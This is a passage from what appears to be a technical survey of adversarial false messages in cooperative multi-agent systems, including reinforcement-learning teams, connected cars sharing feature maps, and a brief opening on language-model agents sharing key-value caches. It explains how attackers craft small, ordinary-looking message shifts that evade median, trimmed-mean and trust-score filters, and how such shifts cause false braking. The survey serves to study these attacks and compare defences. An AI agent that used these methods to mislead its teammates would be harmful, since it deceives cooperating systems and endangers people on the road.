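If all five senders are honest, the median in each coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.54. That is larger than the attacker's shift, but the errors have random signs and mostly cancel, so the typical change in the score gap is

$$\sqrt{64} \times 0.1 \times 0.54 \approx 0.43$$

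If an attacker picks its signs at random, its shifts partly cancel in the same way. Together they typically change the gap by $\sqrt{64} \times 0.1 \times 0.297 \approx 0.24$, which is less than the change from honest noise. The last column below also includes the honest noise that remains during an attack.

| Source of the change | Typical change in the score gap | Chance of overcoming a margin of 1 |
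|---|---|---|
| Honest noise, no attacker | 0.43 | 1% |
| Attacker's shift, random signs | 0.24 | 3% |
| Attacker's shift, signs matched to the weights | 1.9 | 97% |

The attacker doesn't need extreme values for this. A message one standard deviation from the honest mean in every coordinate moves the median by 0.26 on average, which still changes the gap by about 1.7.

The damage therefore depends on how well the attacker knows a useful direction. An attacker that gets 75% of the signs right changes the gap by about 0.95, and one that gets 60% right changes it by only 0.38. Trial and error works poorly in 64 dimensions, where an attacker that tested ten random sets of signs and kept the most harmful would change the gap by about 0.37.

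Message length also matters. With equal weights, an aligned shift has $\sqrt{d}$ times the effect of a randomly directed one, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. The factor is 8 for 64 coordinates but only about 1.4 for a position report of two numbers. It is also smaller if the receiver's choice depends on just a few of the coordinates.

The calculation assumes that honest errors in different coordinates are independent, which may not hold for learned messages. If misjudging one distance shifts all 64 numbers together in the direction of the weights, honest noise changes the gap by about 3.4, and the attacker's shift is no longer unusual. A team that performs well despite such noise must have margins wide enough to withstand the attack too.

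Experimental results are consistent with the calculation but don't test it cleanly. *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested four attacks on teams of five agents in three tasks. Random noise did less harm than the other three attacks, two of which followed the gradient of the victim's policy. However, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, while the gradient attacks could move each number by 1 or even 1.5, so some of the difference in harm must come from the size of the changes.

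### How much reward a wrong action costs

A standard bound links the chance of a changed action to the team's total loss. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average chance per step, during an attacked run, that the attack changes the receiver's action. Let $c$ be the most future reward that one changed action can cost if everyone acts normally afterwards. Over a run of $H$ steps,

$$\text{expected loss} \leq \varepsilon c H$$

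To see why, suppose an attack stops after some number of steps. Continuing it for one more step matters only if that changes the action at that step, and the change reduces the reward by at most $c$. Adding these differences over all $H$ steps gives the bound. The argument assumes that a false message does not affect the receiver's memory, because otherwise it could do harm later without changing the current action.

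If the team earns between 0 and 1 point per step, it can lose at most $H$ points from one mistake, so the bound becomes $\varepsilon H^2$. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the same bound, up to a constant and capped at $H$, for agents that learn by copying an expert, and credits it to Ross and Bagnell. The $H$ is squared because of runs in which the agent makes an early mistake and never recovers.

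Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of changing the action at each step of a 100-step run. If each wrong turn loses two points before the robot is back on course, the team loses on average at most 2 of its 100 points. If the first mistake ends the run, the average loss is 37 points. The general bound of $\varepsilon H^2$ allows a loss of all 100 points in both cases, so a useful estimate requires some knowledge of how many points a mistake loses.

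The bound is loose whenever most changed actions lose little reward, because it assumes that every change loses as much as the worst one. In the large traffic simulation, the attack based on the ratio of scores reduced the team's total reward by about one point, a tenth of the penalty for a single collision. The bound is exact for an attacker that changes one action per run, at the moment when the change loses the most reward. Then $\varepsilon = 1/H$ and the loss is $c$. A low average rate of changed actions is therefore weak evidence of safety against an attacker that can choose when to change an action.

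Many learning systems have no fixed horizon. They discount rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per step, so their effective horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) gives an example in which the loss grows with the square of that horizon, so no better general bound exists.

Continuous actions, such as steering angles, have no action margin, so even a tiny shift in the pooled message usually changes the action slightly. The harm depends on whether the environment dampens or amplifies this error. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) describes a worst case for agents that copy an expert, in which errors can grow by a factor of 17/16 per step, or about 21-fold over 50 steps, until they reach a ceiling. An error caused by a false message would grow in the same way in such an environment, but a car that steers back towards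 the middle of its lane shrinks the error.

### Forgiving and unforgiving tasks

A task can tolerate some error because its information is redundant. In one task that Sun and colleagues used, ten distributors each observe a sample of demand from the same 300 buyers and share their figures to estimate what to stock. A distributor with a somewhat wrong estimate stocks somewhat too much or too little, which it can correct at the next step.

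Yu and colleagues used a task with much less redundancy, in which each agent knows where its own treasure is but only its teammates can collect it. Random noise in the messages slowed this team more than it slowed the teams in the other two tasks. The noise had the least effect in a task where five agents search a grid for a stationary prey. An agent in that task can eventually find the prey by itself, so a false message mainly wastes time.

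Redundancy doesn't help much in a task like driving, where one wrong move can be fatal and the attacker can wait for a step with a small margin. The smallest margin at any dangerous moment is what matters in such tasks, and the average margin over the run is a poor guide to it.

### Voting on actions instead of pooling messages

Sun and colleagues proposed a defence called Ablated Message Ensemble (AME), which pools actions instead of messages. An agent trains without an attacker, seeing its own observation and $k$ randomly chosen messages at each step. Once deployed, it runs the trained policy on every possible group of $k$ messages and takes the most common action. If actions are continuous, it takes the median of each component. AME needs only one trained network, but the agent must run it once per group, or 36 times per step for a team of ten with $k = 2$.

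The defence works because most groups contain no false message if $k$ is small. With $N-1$ incoming messages, $C$ of them false, the condition for continuous actions is

$$\binom{N-1-C}{k} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

The table gives the largest group size that satisfies it.

| Messages received | 1 false | 2 false | 3 false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1 | – |
| 8 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
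| 29 | 14 | 8 | 5 |

For discrete actions, the winning action must get more votes than there are groups containing a false message. If two of eight messages are false, 13 of the 28 possible pairs contain at least one false message, so the winner needs at least 14 votes. The receiver can check this at every step by counting votes, if it knows the maximum number of senders that could be compromised.

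When the condition holds, at least one group made up entirely of honest messages must have produced a vote for the winning action. Sun and colleagues call this an action certificate. The certificate holds whatever the false messages contain, so it covers in-distribution messages as well as extreme ones.

The example with 64 coordinates shows the benefit. Suppose the margin is 2 and the policy averages the messages in each pair before applying the same weights. A false message one standard deviation from the honest mean in every coordinate, with signs matched to the weights, changes the score gap by about 3.2 in each of the four pairs that contain it. Those pairs almost always choose the wrong action, but the other six contain only honest messages and almost always choose the right one, so the right action wins by six votes to four. With median pooling, the strongest push aligned with the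 weights would overcome the same margin about 42% of the time.

### What the certificate leaves open

The certificate guarantees only that honest messages could have produced the receiver's action, and some such actions may be bad. In the example of five robots reporting how likely it is that something blocks the road, suppose the compromised robot can also see around the corner and would honestly have reported 0.90, as the one honest robot with a clear view does. The receiver considers pairs of reports and stops if either is high.

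With honest reports, seven of the ten pairs contain a warning and the receiver stops. If the compromised robot reports 0.05 instead, only four pairs contain a warning, and the receiver drives on by six votes to four. The six votes for driving on outnumber the four pairs that contain the false message, so the condition holds and the certificate is valid. Two robots that can't see around the corner would have suggested driving on.

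The reward certificate has the same weakness. For discrete actions, if the conditions hold at every step, the reward under attack is no lower than the lowest reward the policy could get with random groups of honest messages and no attack. In the road example, the runs that count toward this minimum include driving into the obstacle. Sun and colleagues also write that adversarial communication cannot lower the reward of an agent trained with AME. This claim is too strong, because the guarantee compares the reward under attack only with the worst run without an attack, not with the average one.

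For continuous actions, each component of the chosen action stays within the range that groups of honest messages suggest. If those groups suggest driving at 40 and 50 miles per hour, 45 is probably safe. But if some suggest steering left around an obstacle and others right, the range includes driving straight into it. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that such cases exist, and bound the lost reward by

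$$\frac{\epsilon_R + \gamma V_{\max}\epsilon_P}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $\epsilon_R$ is the largest difference in immediate reward between two actions in the range, $\epsilon_P$ measures how differently the two actions can change the state of the world, and $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward in absolute value. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, $V_{\max}$ can be 100. If $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_P$ are both 0.01, the bound is also 100, so it doesn't rule out the team losing all its reward. The guarantee is therefore useful only when the honest groups nearly agree or when wrong actions do very little harm in the task.

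A version of AME that needs less computation uses randomly selected groups, and its guarantee holds only with some probability. With eight messages, two of them false, a single random pair is free of false messages 54% of the time. With five random pairs, the chance that most are free of false messages is only 57%. These probabilities apply to a single step, so they offer little assurance over a long run.

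### Rewards measured with Ablated Message Ensemble

Results in the tests were better than these worst cases. In one task, nine agents each searched for food of their own colour. An agent lost half a point for every step until it had eaten its food, and one point for touching poison. In the other task, the ten distributors managed their stock. Sun and colleagues set $k = 2$, which covers up to two compromised senders in both tasks. They tested simple attacks and attackers trained by reinforcement learning to minimise the victim's reward.

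With one or two compromised senders, AME earned about the same reward as it did with none. With three, more than its guarantee covers, it still did better than agents without a defence and agents trained against attackers. Under the strongest attacks, those agents sometimes earned less than agents that didn't communicate. AME also kept its accuracy in a task where nine agents jointly classified handwritten digits using learned messages, even when six of the eight incoming messages were random.

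None of these attacks had to stay within the honest spread. In the food task, the simple attack set every number in a message to −1 or 1, the limits of the permitted range. Some of the attacks on the distributors were more plausible, such as one that shuffled the sender's true demand figures between products. The trained attackers could send messages within the honest spread if those worked best, so the results are some evidence that AME resists such messages too. But reinforcement learning may not find the best attack. The tests also did not separately vary how much honest groups disagree, and a hidden message is most dangerous when they do.

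AME also reduces reward when nobody attacks. Sun and colleagues found that larger groups earned more reward without an attacker, because the policy could use more information at once. With groups of $k$ messages drawn from $N-1$, each message appears in only $k/(N-1)$ of the groups, or a quarter for pairs drawn from eight. When Yu and colleagues tested AME on their three tasks, it gave some protection but performed poorly without an attack. They attribute this to the vote blocking information that only one agent has.

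Their test was hard for AME. With five agents, each receiver gets four messages, and the condition then allows only one message per group. The attack also altered each message independently with a fixed probability, so it sometimes altered half of them or more. AME is built on the assumption that this never happens, but at a probability of 0.3 it happens in 35% of steps. *Robust Multi-agent Communication via Multi-view Message Certification* (2023) offers a different certificate that does not require a limit on how many message channels an attacker can alter.

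## Measured damage in teams trained by reinforcement learning

Most experiments on false messages limit how far a false message may differ from the one the sender would honestly have sent. A message can meet this limit and still fall outside the honest spread. In the first example, the four honest robots reported eastings with a standard deviation of 0.22 metres. If a compromised robot measured 10.0 metres and could alter its report by up to one metre, it might send 11.0, which is 4.5 standard deviations from the honest mean. Where honest messages differ widely, the same limit could rule out messages that would look ordinary. Experiments with a fixed limit therefore show how sensitive a trained team is to altered messages, but not how much harm a message within the honest spread can do.

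### Small changes to the messages one agent receives

*Finding the Weakest Link* has the broadest measurements, covering thirty scenarios that combine five tasks, two ways of communicating and three rates of attack. The attacker knew the agents' networks completely. At each attacked time step, it chose one victim and altered some of the messages sent to that agent, moving each by a distance of at most 1. The agents had no filter and read every incoming message separately as part of their observation, so there was no pooled value that a median could protect.

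In the navigation task, three agents had to find a location and gather there. In PredatorPrey, three predators had to cooperate to catch six prey, earning 10 points per catch and losing half a point for each failed attempt. One version allowed moves in four directions on a grid, and the other also allowed diagonal moves. One traffic junction had up to five cars, and the other had up to 20. The table gives the team's reward under the most harmful of the eight main attacks when agents shared their full observations.

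| Task | No attack | A quarter of steps attacked | Half | Three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 1.56 | 1.56 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| PredatorPrey, four directions | 42.4 | 38.3 | 34.6 | 31.4 |
| PredatorPrey, with diagonals | 35.6 | 24.0 | 21.7 | 17.1 |
| Small traffic junction | −1.33 | −3.62 | −9.82 | −18.3 |
| Large traffic junction | −28.2 | −169.8 | −218.4 | −261.1 |

The attacks did the most damage at the junctions, where one wrong move can cause a collision. The predators lost between a quarter and a half of their reward at the highest attack rate. In navigation, no attack lowered the reward when it was used only a quarter of the time.

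Attacks mostly failed against RIAL, the protocol with four possible symbols. At the large junction, most changed the victim's action in no more than 3% of the steps they targeted, compared with 96% or more when agents shared observations. No attack significantly changed how many prey the predators caught or how many cars collided at the small junction. But the navigation team's reward under RIAL fell from 0.68 to about zero when the adversary attacked three quarters of the time.

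At the large junction, the damage depended heavily on when the attacker struck and which victim it chose. An attacker can aim to stop the victim from taking its best action, or to make it take the action it rates worst. At a junction the two aims are the same, because a car can only stop or go. Yet when the attacker struck half the time and picked messages at random, the first aim left the reward at −31.0, close to its level without an attack, while the second cut it to −227.7.

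The likely explanation is timing, because the attacker attacks when the gradient of its loss function is large, and each aim has its own loss function. For the first aim, the gradient tends to be large when the victim is nearly indifferent between stopping and going, so a wrong choice lowers the reward only a little. For the second aim, it tends to be large when the victim strongly prefers one action. The attack timed by the action margin, which cut the reward to −188.7, also pursued the first aim and picked its messages at random.

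The choice of message mattered less. Altering the messages with the largest gradients did at least as much harm as altering random ones in 29 of the 30 scenarios, but the two were about equal in many of these. Choosing messages by gradient helped most clearly in PredatorPrey with diagonal moves, where it lowered the reward from 20.8 to 17.1 at the highest attack rate. It brought no benefit at the large junction. The full method, which chose the message, victim and moment by gradient and used one of the two new loss functions, had the greatest impact in half the scenarios. In that half, it improved on the other attacks by 42% on average, according to *Finding the Weakest Link*.

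To time its lies this well, a compromised teammate would have to know roughly how the receiver scores its actions.

The altered messages may have been easy to spot. The paper doesn't report how much honest messages varied, so its limit of 1 can't be converted into a value of $z$. In tasks where observations take only certain values, a slightly altered observation is also one that no honest agent could send. *Finding the Weakest Link* notes that receivers could remove small changes by replacing such a message with the nearest valid one, but it doesn't test this defence.

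### A trimmed mean during training

Lee and Panagou tested a trimmed mean in a team of ten simulated agents learning to form a circle around a landmark. The agents shared training parameters, not messages. Each saw only its own reward, so it had to average its parameters with its neighbours' to learn what was good for the whole team.

At each step of the exchange, the attack corrupted one or two of the links to a particular agent by adding a positive offset to the parameters sent over them. The offset was proportional to the parameters' average size and capped at 1. Teams that used a trimmed mean, either alone or with a second defence based on projection, settled at a visibly lower reward than a team that was not under attack. Lee and Panagou present the rewards only as curves, so the exact loss is unclear.

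They give two reasons why trimming leaves a lasting error. False values inside the accepted range are not removed, and they pull the average in the direction the attacker wants. Trimming also makes the exchange uneven, because one agent may discard a neighbour's value while the neighbour keeps the agent's. Some agents' rewards then count for more than others', so the team no longer learns from the true average.

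The experiment can't separate these effects because it has no run that uses a trimmed mean without an attack. Filtering alone may reduce the reward, and that loss could be large here. In the simplest network of the kind used in the experiment, seven of the ten agents receive messages from only three neighbours when the defence allows for one false transmission. Dropping the highest and lowest values then discards at least half of the values they combine. The offset was also not tied to the spread of honest messages. As agents approach agreement, their parameters become very similar, so an offset proportional to the parameters' size would stand out. The theory therefore gives stronger support than the experiment to the claim that hidden values bias learning.

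The proposed defence compares copies of each message, which can reach a receiver directly and through neighbours it shares with the sender. To withstand $F$ false transmissions per step, the method can require at least $2F+1$ such routes between enough pairs of agents to connect the whole team. The receiver accepts a message only if at least $F+1$ copies match exactly. With one false transmission per step, that means at least three routes and two matching copies. In the experiment, teams that used this check earned as much reward as the team not under attack.

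Keeping the shift small doesn't help the attacker here, because an altered copy fails to match whether it is off by 0.01 or by 100. The same check could protect ordinary messages if the team has time for a second round of messages at each step, but like a checksum, it would not stop a compromised teammate.

### Earlier attacks and filters

Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, trained an attacker by reinforcement learning to minimise the team's reward, with a penalty for moving its messages far from the honest ones. They first tested it on three predators that communicated through CommNet. Before training, the attacker was in effect adding random noise, and the team's return hardly changed. After training, the attacker reduced the return by 40% in one version of the task and 33% in another. A median or trimmed mean could not have been relied on to help, because each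 honest predator heard from only two teammates, one of which was the attacker.

The attack was weaker against TarMAC, a system that weights messages by attention. At a traffic junction with up to five cars, TarMAC's success rate fell from 99.9% to 87.2%. With up to 20 cars it fell from 94.9% to 88.8%, a drop smaller than the uncertainty in the result.

Xue and colleagues then trained a filter to detect suspicious messages and reconstruct the originals. It restored most of the lost performance against the attacker it had trained on. When they froze the filter and retrained the CommNet attacker against it, the return fell by about 30% and 20% in the two versions. Training the filter against a population of attackers made it somewhat more robust. In the one case where they displayed the messages, the false ones looked quite different from the originals, so the distance penalty did not keep them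 hidden.

Mitchell and colleagues came closest to testing a median against a learned attacker in operation. In their coverage task, one of six agents learned to send messages that helped it claim more of the grid. The table gives the average share of the grid that each honest agent covered in the first 58 steps.

| How honest agents pooled messages | No attacker | One attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 12.0% | 5.8% |
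| Median | 8.5% | 8.4% |
| No communication | 7.6% | – |

The median blocked almost all of the manipulation, even though the attacker had trained against it. But the median had also removed most of the benefit of communicating, so the attacker had little to take away. The result does not show how a median would perform in a team that still gained a lot from communicating through it. The training also penalised the attacker for sending messages far from its honest one, but did not confine those messages to the spread of honest teammates' messages.

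In the paper's image task, the cautious attacker stayed within the range of normal messages over all images, rather than the spread among teammates looking at the same image. Like a trimmed mean, the paper's filter had to allow for enough attackers. With two cautious attackers among eight agents, accuracy was 57.8% when the filter allowed for one attacker and 74.8% when it allowed for two. In the six-agent version, an attacker trained against the filter reduced accuracy to 63.5%, ten points lower than the cautious attacker did.

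Yu and colleagues tested a filter, which Ma and Li did not. It turns each message into a score for every possible action, then gives less weight to messages that seem unreliable given what the receiver has seen and remembers. For training, they labelled a message reliable if it favoured the action the agent would have taken without interference. Across their three tasks, the filter did better overall than Ablated Message Ensemble or agents trained against attacks. However, their attackers could change a message by any amount, and the false messages in the training data were either random or came from a deliberately strong attack. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the filter becomes less robust when messages carry information that only the sender has.

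The table compares these experiments by what the attacker knew, what limited its messages and how the receivers pooled them.

| Experiment | Team | Attacker's knowledge | Limit on the false message | Pooling | Within the honest spread? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Finding the Weakest Link* | 3 to 20 agents | Everything | Distance of at most 1 from the original | None | Not measured |
| Lee and Panagou, training only | 10 agents, 1 or 2 false links | The parameters sent | Offset proportional to the parameters' size | Trimmed mean | Not measured |
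| Xue and colleagues | 3 to 20 agents, 1 or 2 attackers | What its own agent sees and hears | Penalty for distance from the original | Average, attention, learned filter | Apparently not |
| Mitchell and colleagues, images | 6 or 8 agents, 1 to 3 attackers | The agents' networks, but not the filter | Normal range of honest messages | Weighted sum | Over all images, but not for each one |
| Mitchell and colleagues, coverage | 6 agents, 1 attacker | The agents' networks | Penalty for distance from the original | Median | Not measured |
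| Ma and Li | 2 agents, 1 attacker | Its own agent's network | 0.3 per number | Average | Not measured |
| Yu and colleagues | 5 agents, messages altered at random | The agents' networks in three of four attacks | None | Learned weights | Not required |

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments applied ALIE to a team in operation whose receivers pool messages with a median or trimmed mean. A search found no published test of that combination, though one may exist.

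Such a test needs a team large enough for the filters to work. With eleven agents, each receives ten messages, and the experimenter can compromise one to four of the senders. The team should train with its aggregator in place, which the team that used a median in the coverage task did not do.

Two tasks would be enough to start, one in which teammates see much the same thing and one in which each has information the others lack. The large traffic junction would be a good candidate for the first if nearby cars share most of their view. The treasure task that Yu and colleagues used would suit the second.

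At each step, the experimenter computes the honest mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ in each coordinate, and has every compromised teammate send

$$m_k = \mu_k + z\,\sigma_k\,q_k$$

where each $q_k$ is 1 or −1 and sets the direction of the shift. Values of $z$ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25 would cover the range that matters for most teams of this size. The direction needs to vary separately from the size, since the harm depends so much on it. The runs would compare the following messages.

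| What compromised teammates send | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| Their honest messages | Normal performance with this aggregator |
| Random draws from the honest distribution at that step | Harm from ordinary-looking noise |
| The honest mean ($z = 0$) | Effect of losing their own information |
| A shift with random signs | Effect of size without a useful direction |
| A shift with every sign the same, as in ALIE | Harm from an attacker that doesn't know the policy |
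| A shift with signs matched to the receiver's policy | Harm from a well-informed attacker |

The random draws are the main control. If a shift lowers the reward no more than they do, the team has lost useful messages, but the attacker has gained nothing by choosing the values carefully. The draws should keep the correlations between message coordinates, or the comparison will underestimate the damage from noise.

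*Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* shows why a strong control matters. It compared attacks on agents' observations with several kinds of random noise under the same size limit, and reported whichever noise did the most harm. One attack, which used carefully constructed patterns without reading the observations, struggled to do significantly more harm than that noise in three of six StarCraft battles.

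The aggregators should include averaging, the median, the trimmed mean and Krum, because the damage will probably follow a different curve for each. Under averaging, the pooled value moves in proportion to $z$ without limit. Under the median and the trimmed mean, the movement levels off once the attackers' values lie beyond those of most honest senders.

Krum should output the attacker's message until $z$ is too large, then switch to an honest message. For long messages, the simple model used earlier predicts this switch at a $z$ of about 1 when one sender out of ten is compromised and 1.5 when three are. At $z = 0$, Krum would probably output the honest mean, which is more accurate than any single honest message, so the attackers might improve the team's reward. If the measured rewards did not match these predictions, the likely reasons would be that honest messages are clustered or that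 the receivers' action margins are wide enough that the shift doesn't change their actions.

Experiments should also test each setting with a weaker attacker that estimates the mean and spread of honest messages from its own messages and those it received one step earlier. Comparing the two attackers would show how much of the damage depends on knowledge that a real attacker may lack.

Detecting a small drop in a team's success rate takes many runs. If a team normally succeeds 90% of the time, about 200 runs per setting give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 80%, but detecting a fall to 88% with the same probability takes about 3,800. The runs should cover several separately trained teams, since any one team may have learned an unusually fragile or robust way of communicating.

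The experimenter should record how long the team takes as well as its reward. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* found that its strongest attack on observations made runs of a food-gathering task almost four times as long. Recording the time would also reveal an attack that delays a team without stopping it from finishing its task.

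## Measured damage among connected vehicles and language-model agents

Connected cars and language-model agents exchange much longer messages than the simulated teams in the previous experiments. Researchers have attacked both kinds of message with changes meant to look ordinary, and several have measured how often existing checks detect these changes.

In collaborative perception, cars share sensor information so that each can detect objects hidden from its own view. Hu, Tao and colleagues (2025) describe the usual method in *CP-Guard+*. Each car uses a neural network to turn its laser or camera data into a feature map, a grid of the surroundings with a list of learned numbers in every cell. When a nearby car receives this map, it aligns the map with its own position, combines it with its own map, and decodes the result into boxes around detected objects.

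Language-model agents can also share internal numbers. For each piece of text it reads, a language model stores numbers in a key-value cache, which it uses to choose its next word. Beheshti and Xu (2026) explain in *KVMARK* that agents running the same model can send this cache instead of a written message, and the recipient continues as if it had read the text itself. Like a feature map, the cache is a message vector that the receiver fuses with what it already has.

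### Attacks on shared feature maps

Research on such attacks goes back to *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2021). Each attacker could change each number in its map by at most 0.1 and had full knowledge of the receiver's network. The table shows how well a receiving car detected other vehicles under attack, measured by average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when the car misses vehicles or reports ones that aren't there. The number of cars includes the receiver and the attackers, who planned their changes together.

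| Cars | No attack | One attacker | Two attackers | Three attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.2 | 7.6 | – | – |
| 4 | 89.9 | 52.3 | 28.3 | 12.1 |
| 6 | 92.9 | 76.2 | 54.5 | 35.1 |

A single attacker did less harm as more honest cars joined, which Tu and colleagues attribute to the attacker's smaller weight in the pooled result. But the share of compromised cars doesn't fully explain the harm. With half the cars compromised, the score was 7.6 in a group of two, 28.3 in a group of four and 35.1 in a group of six.

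Random changes of up to 0.1 had no effect on detection, which supports the earlier argument that direction matters more than size in a long message. The attacker needs to know the receiver's network to find a harmful direction. When it used a separately trained network as a substitute, the detection score in groups of two fell only from 82.2 to 81.3. Training the substitute to imitate intercepted messages lowered the score to 72.5, still far above the 7.6 the attacker reached with full knowledge of the network. Full knowledge is a realistic assumption for cars that all run the same network.

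Training the receiver against the attack worked well. In groups of four, a network trained with one attacker present scored 90.0 under that attack, almost the same as without an attack. Against three attackers it still scored 75.3, compared with 12.1 for the original network. This defence requires the designer to know roughly what kind of attack to expect.

### Moving a car by half a metre

A lower detection score doesn't show whether a car would crash. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) traces how a small false shift in a vehicle's detected position affects the receiving car's braking. The attacker controls one car with a valid identity and alters the part of that car's feature map around another vehicle, usually by making the values there larger than normal, so that the receiver detects that vehicle slightly out of place. The attacker knows the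 detection network but not the software that tracks vehicles, predicts their paths and plans the receiver's driving. It must also send its map before it knows what the other cars are sending at that moment.

Existing defences often compare whole feature maps, and a small local change hardly alters the total. The grid has about 140,000 cells, and shifting one vehicle changes about 50 of them. Suppose the altered cells differ from the other cars' cells ten times as much as usual. The average difference over the whole map then rises by only

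$$\frac{50 \times 9}{140{,}000} \approx 0.3\%$$

The average more than doubles if the comparison covers only the 400 or so cells around the vehicle. LUCIA, a defence that gives each sender a trust score based on whole-map distances, lowered the attacker's score only from 0.509 to 0.494 in the experiments.

Defences that compare detected bounding boxes instead of feature maps have a similar weakness. A shifted box still overlaps most of the original, so it can pass a check designed to catch invented or deleted vehicles.

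Zhang and colleagues first tested attacks on single frames, with shifts of 0.5 to 2 metres in random directions. They counted an attack as successful if the detected box overlapped the attacker's chosen box by more than half. This measure is somewhat generous because the two boxes overlap anyway when the shift is short. An older method that barely moved the detected boxes still succeeded in 9% to 15% of simulated cases.

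The paper's own defence, PoseGuard, compares the senders' features only in the area around one object. The table shows how well the attack worked with and without the enlarged values, and how often PoseGuard detected it when set to raise a false alarm on 5% of harmless cases. AttFusion, V2VNet and CoBEVT are networks that fuse feature maps.

| Fusion network and data | Enlarged values: success | Enlarged values: caught | Normal-sized values: success | Normal-sized values: caught |
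|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion, simulated | 75% | 96% | 42% | 9% |
| V2VNet, simulated | 94% | 99% | 68% | 15% |
| CoBEVT, simulated | 93% | 98% | 62% | 10% |
| AttFusion, real recordings | 76% | 81% | 58% | 9% |

The two whole-map defences tested caught only 7% to 10% of the attacks with enlarged values, little more than their false-alarm rate. PoseGuard caught nearly all of them in simulation, but it mostly reacted to the values' unusual size. When the values were a normal size, it did little better than the whole-map defences had.

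An attacker facing PoseGuard would therefore do better with the weaker version of the attack, which uses normal-sized values. If success and detection are independent, the version with enlarged values succeeds undetected in about 1% to 15% of cases, depending on the network and data, compared with 38% to 58% for the normal-sized version. The normal-sized version is also closer to the spread of honest messages, although Zhang and colleagues did not measure that spread.

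### From a false position to hard braking

Small errors in a car's apparent position are dangerous mainly when software uses several frames to estimate how the car is moving. Zhang and colleagues altered three frames, a tenth of a second apart, and limited each shift to half a metre. A car that seems to drift half a metre sideways over those 0.2 seconds has an apparent sideways speed of 2.5 metres per second, which would take it five metres across the road in two seconds. Tracking software smooths out some of this. The shifts typically produced a tracking error of about 1.4 metres, which led to an average error of three to five metres in the predicted path.

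Harm can build up gradually when receivers have a memory, but here it took less than a second. A limit on each message is therefore a poor guide to the resulting harm.

Most wrong predictions are harmless because a predicted path can bend away from the receiver as easily as towards it. The researchers called a scenario dangerous if the other vehicle's predicted path came within three metres of the receiver, close enough to make typical driving software brake hard. The table gives the share of scenarios that became dangerous, grouped by what the attacker knew about the receiver's path predictor.

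| Fusion network and data | Full access to the predictor | Could only query the predictor | Planned with a different predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion, simulated | 25% | 19% | 50% |
| V2VNet, simulated | 46% | 28% | 38% |
| CoBEVT, simulated | 38% | 24% | 46% |
| AttFusion, real recordings | 11% | 7% | 9% |

The paper's headline range of 25% to 50% comes from simulated traffic. In recordings of real traffic, the share was 7% to 11%, perhaps partly because the vehicles were further apart. Without an attack, the predicted paths came within about seven metres of each other on average in the recordings, compared with 4.6 metres in the simulations.

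The last column is surprisingly high for an attacker that planned with the wrong predictor. The receiver's predictor in that test reacts strongly to noisy positions, which suggests that part of the danger came from the predictor and not from the attacker's planning. The paper doesn't include a comparison with random shifts of up to half a metre, which would have shown how large that part was.

Existing defences caught at most 13% of these attacks in the simulated scenarios, again with a 5% false-alarm rate. PoseGuard caught 58% to 84% in those scenarios and about half in the real recordings. All of these attacks used enlarged values, so the figures don't measure how well PoseGuard would detect the version that was hard for it to detect. The tests also assumed that PoseGuard had already identified the right object. In use, it must first detect that the fused position disagrees with the car's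 own sensors, and a shift of half a metre may be too small for that.

Zhang and colleagues then let a simulated car react to what it perceived. When they made a vehicle in the next lane appear to be in the car's path, the car braked on a clear road in 9 of 12 runs, losing on average about half its speed within a second. When they made a stopped vehicle in the car's path appear to be outside it, the car braked late in 4 of 10 runs, and some of these ended in collisions at about 13 kilometres per hour. PoseGuard raised an alarm in all 22 runs.

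With so few runs, the true rate of false braking could be anywhere from 43% to 95%. On some roads that the attacker's search had picked as vulnerable, the receiver did not brake on a second run. Still, this is the most complete evidence in either field that small false shifts can cause physically dangerous behaviour. The receiver's only partner in these runs was the attacker, so no honest third car could contradict the false position.

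### Several attackers that resemble one another

A receiver would benefit from more honest partners, but a distance-based filter can fail when there are more attackers. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GLST*, tested an attack designed to mislead the receiver where it is unsure while keeping the feature map looking ordinary where the receiver is confident. One attacker cut average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.91 to 0.37. Cruder attacks cut it almost to zero but were much more obvious, producing at least 30 false detections per frame, compared with fewer than three for this attack.

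The table shows the scores with three defences under the ordinary-looking attack. ROBOSAC looks for a subset of senders whose combined detections agree with the receiver's own. GLST uses whole-map distances, a closer check of uncertain areas, and a comparison with the receiver's own map.

| Defence | One attacker | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| LUCIA | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
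| ROBOSAC | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| GLST | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

LUCIA protected the receiver almost completely against one attacker but hardly at all against two. According to He and colleagues, the two attackers' maps resemble each other, so each makes the other look trustworthy, even though the attackers chose their changes independently. Krum has the same weakness when several compromised workers send similar vectors.

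GLST and ROBOSAC are more robust, probably because both use the receiver's own view as a reference, but that reference helps little in areas the receiver can't see.

None of these tests resolves the question about half-metre shifts. The attack makes objects disappear or appear, and it is limited by how much it may change the attacker's own map. Hu and colleagues describe the feature maps of honest and malicious cars as highly similar, so they train a classifier on the difference between the receiver's map and each incoming map.

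### Internal states shared between language models

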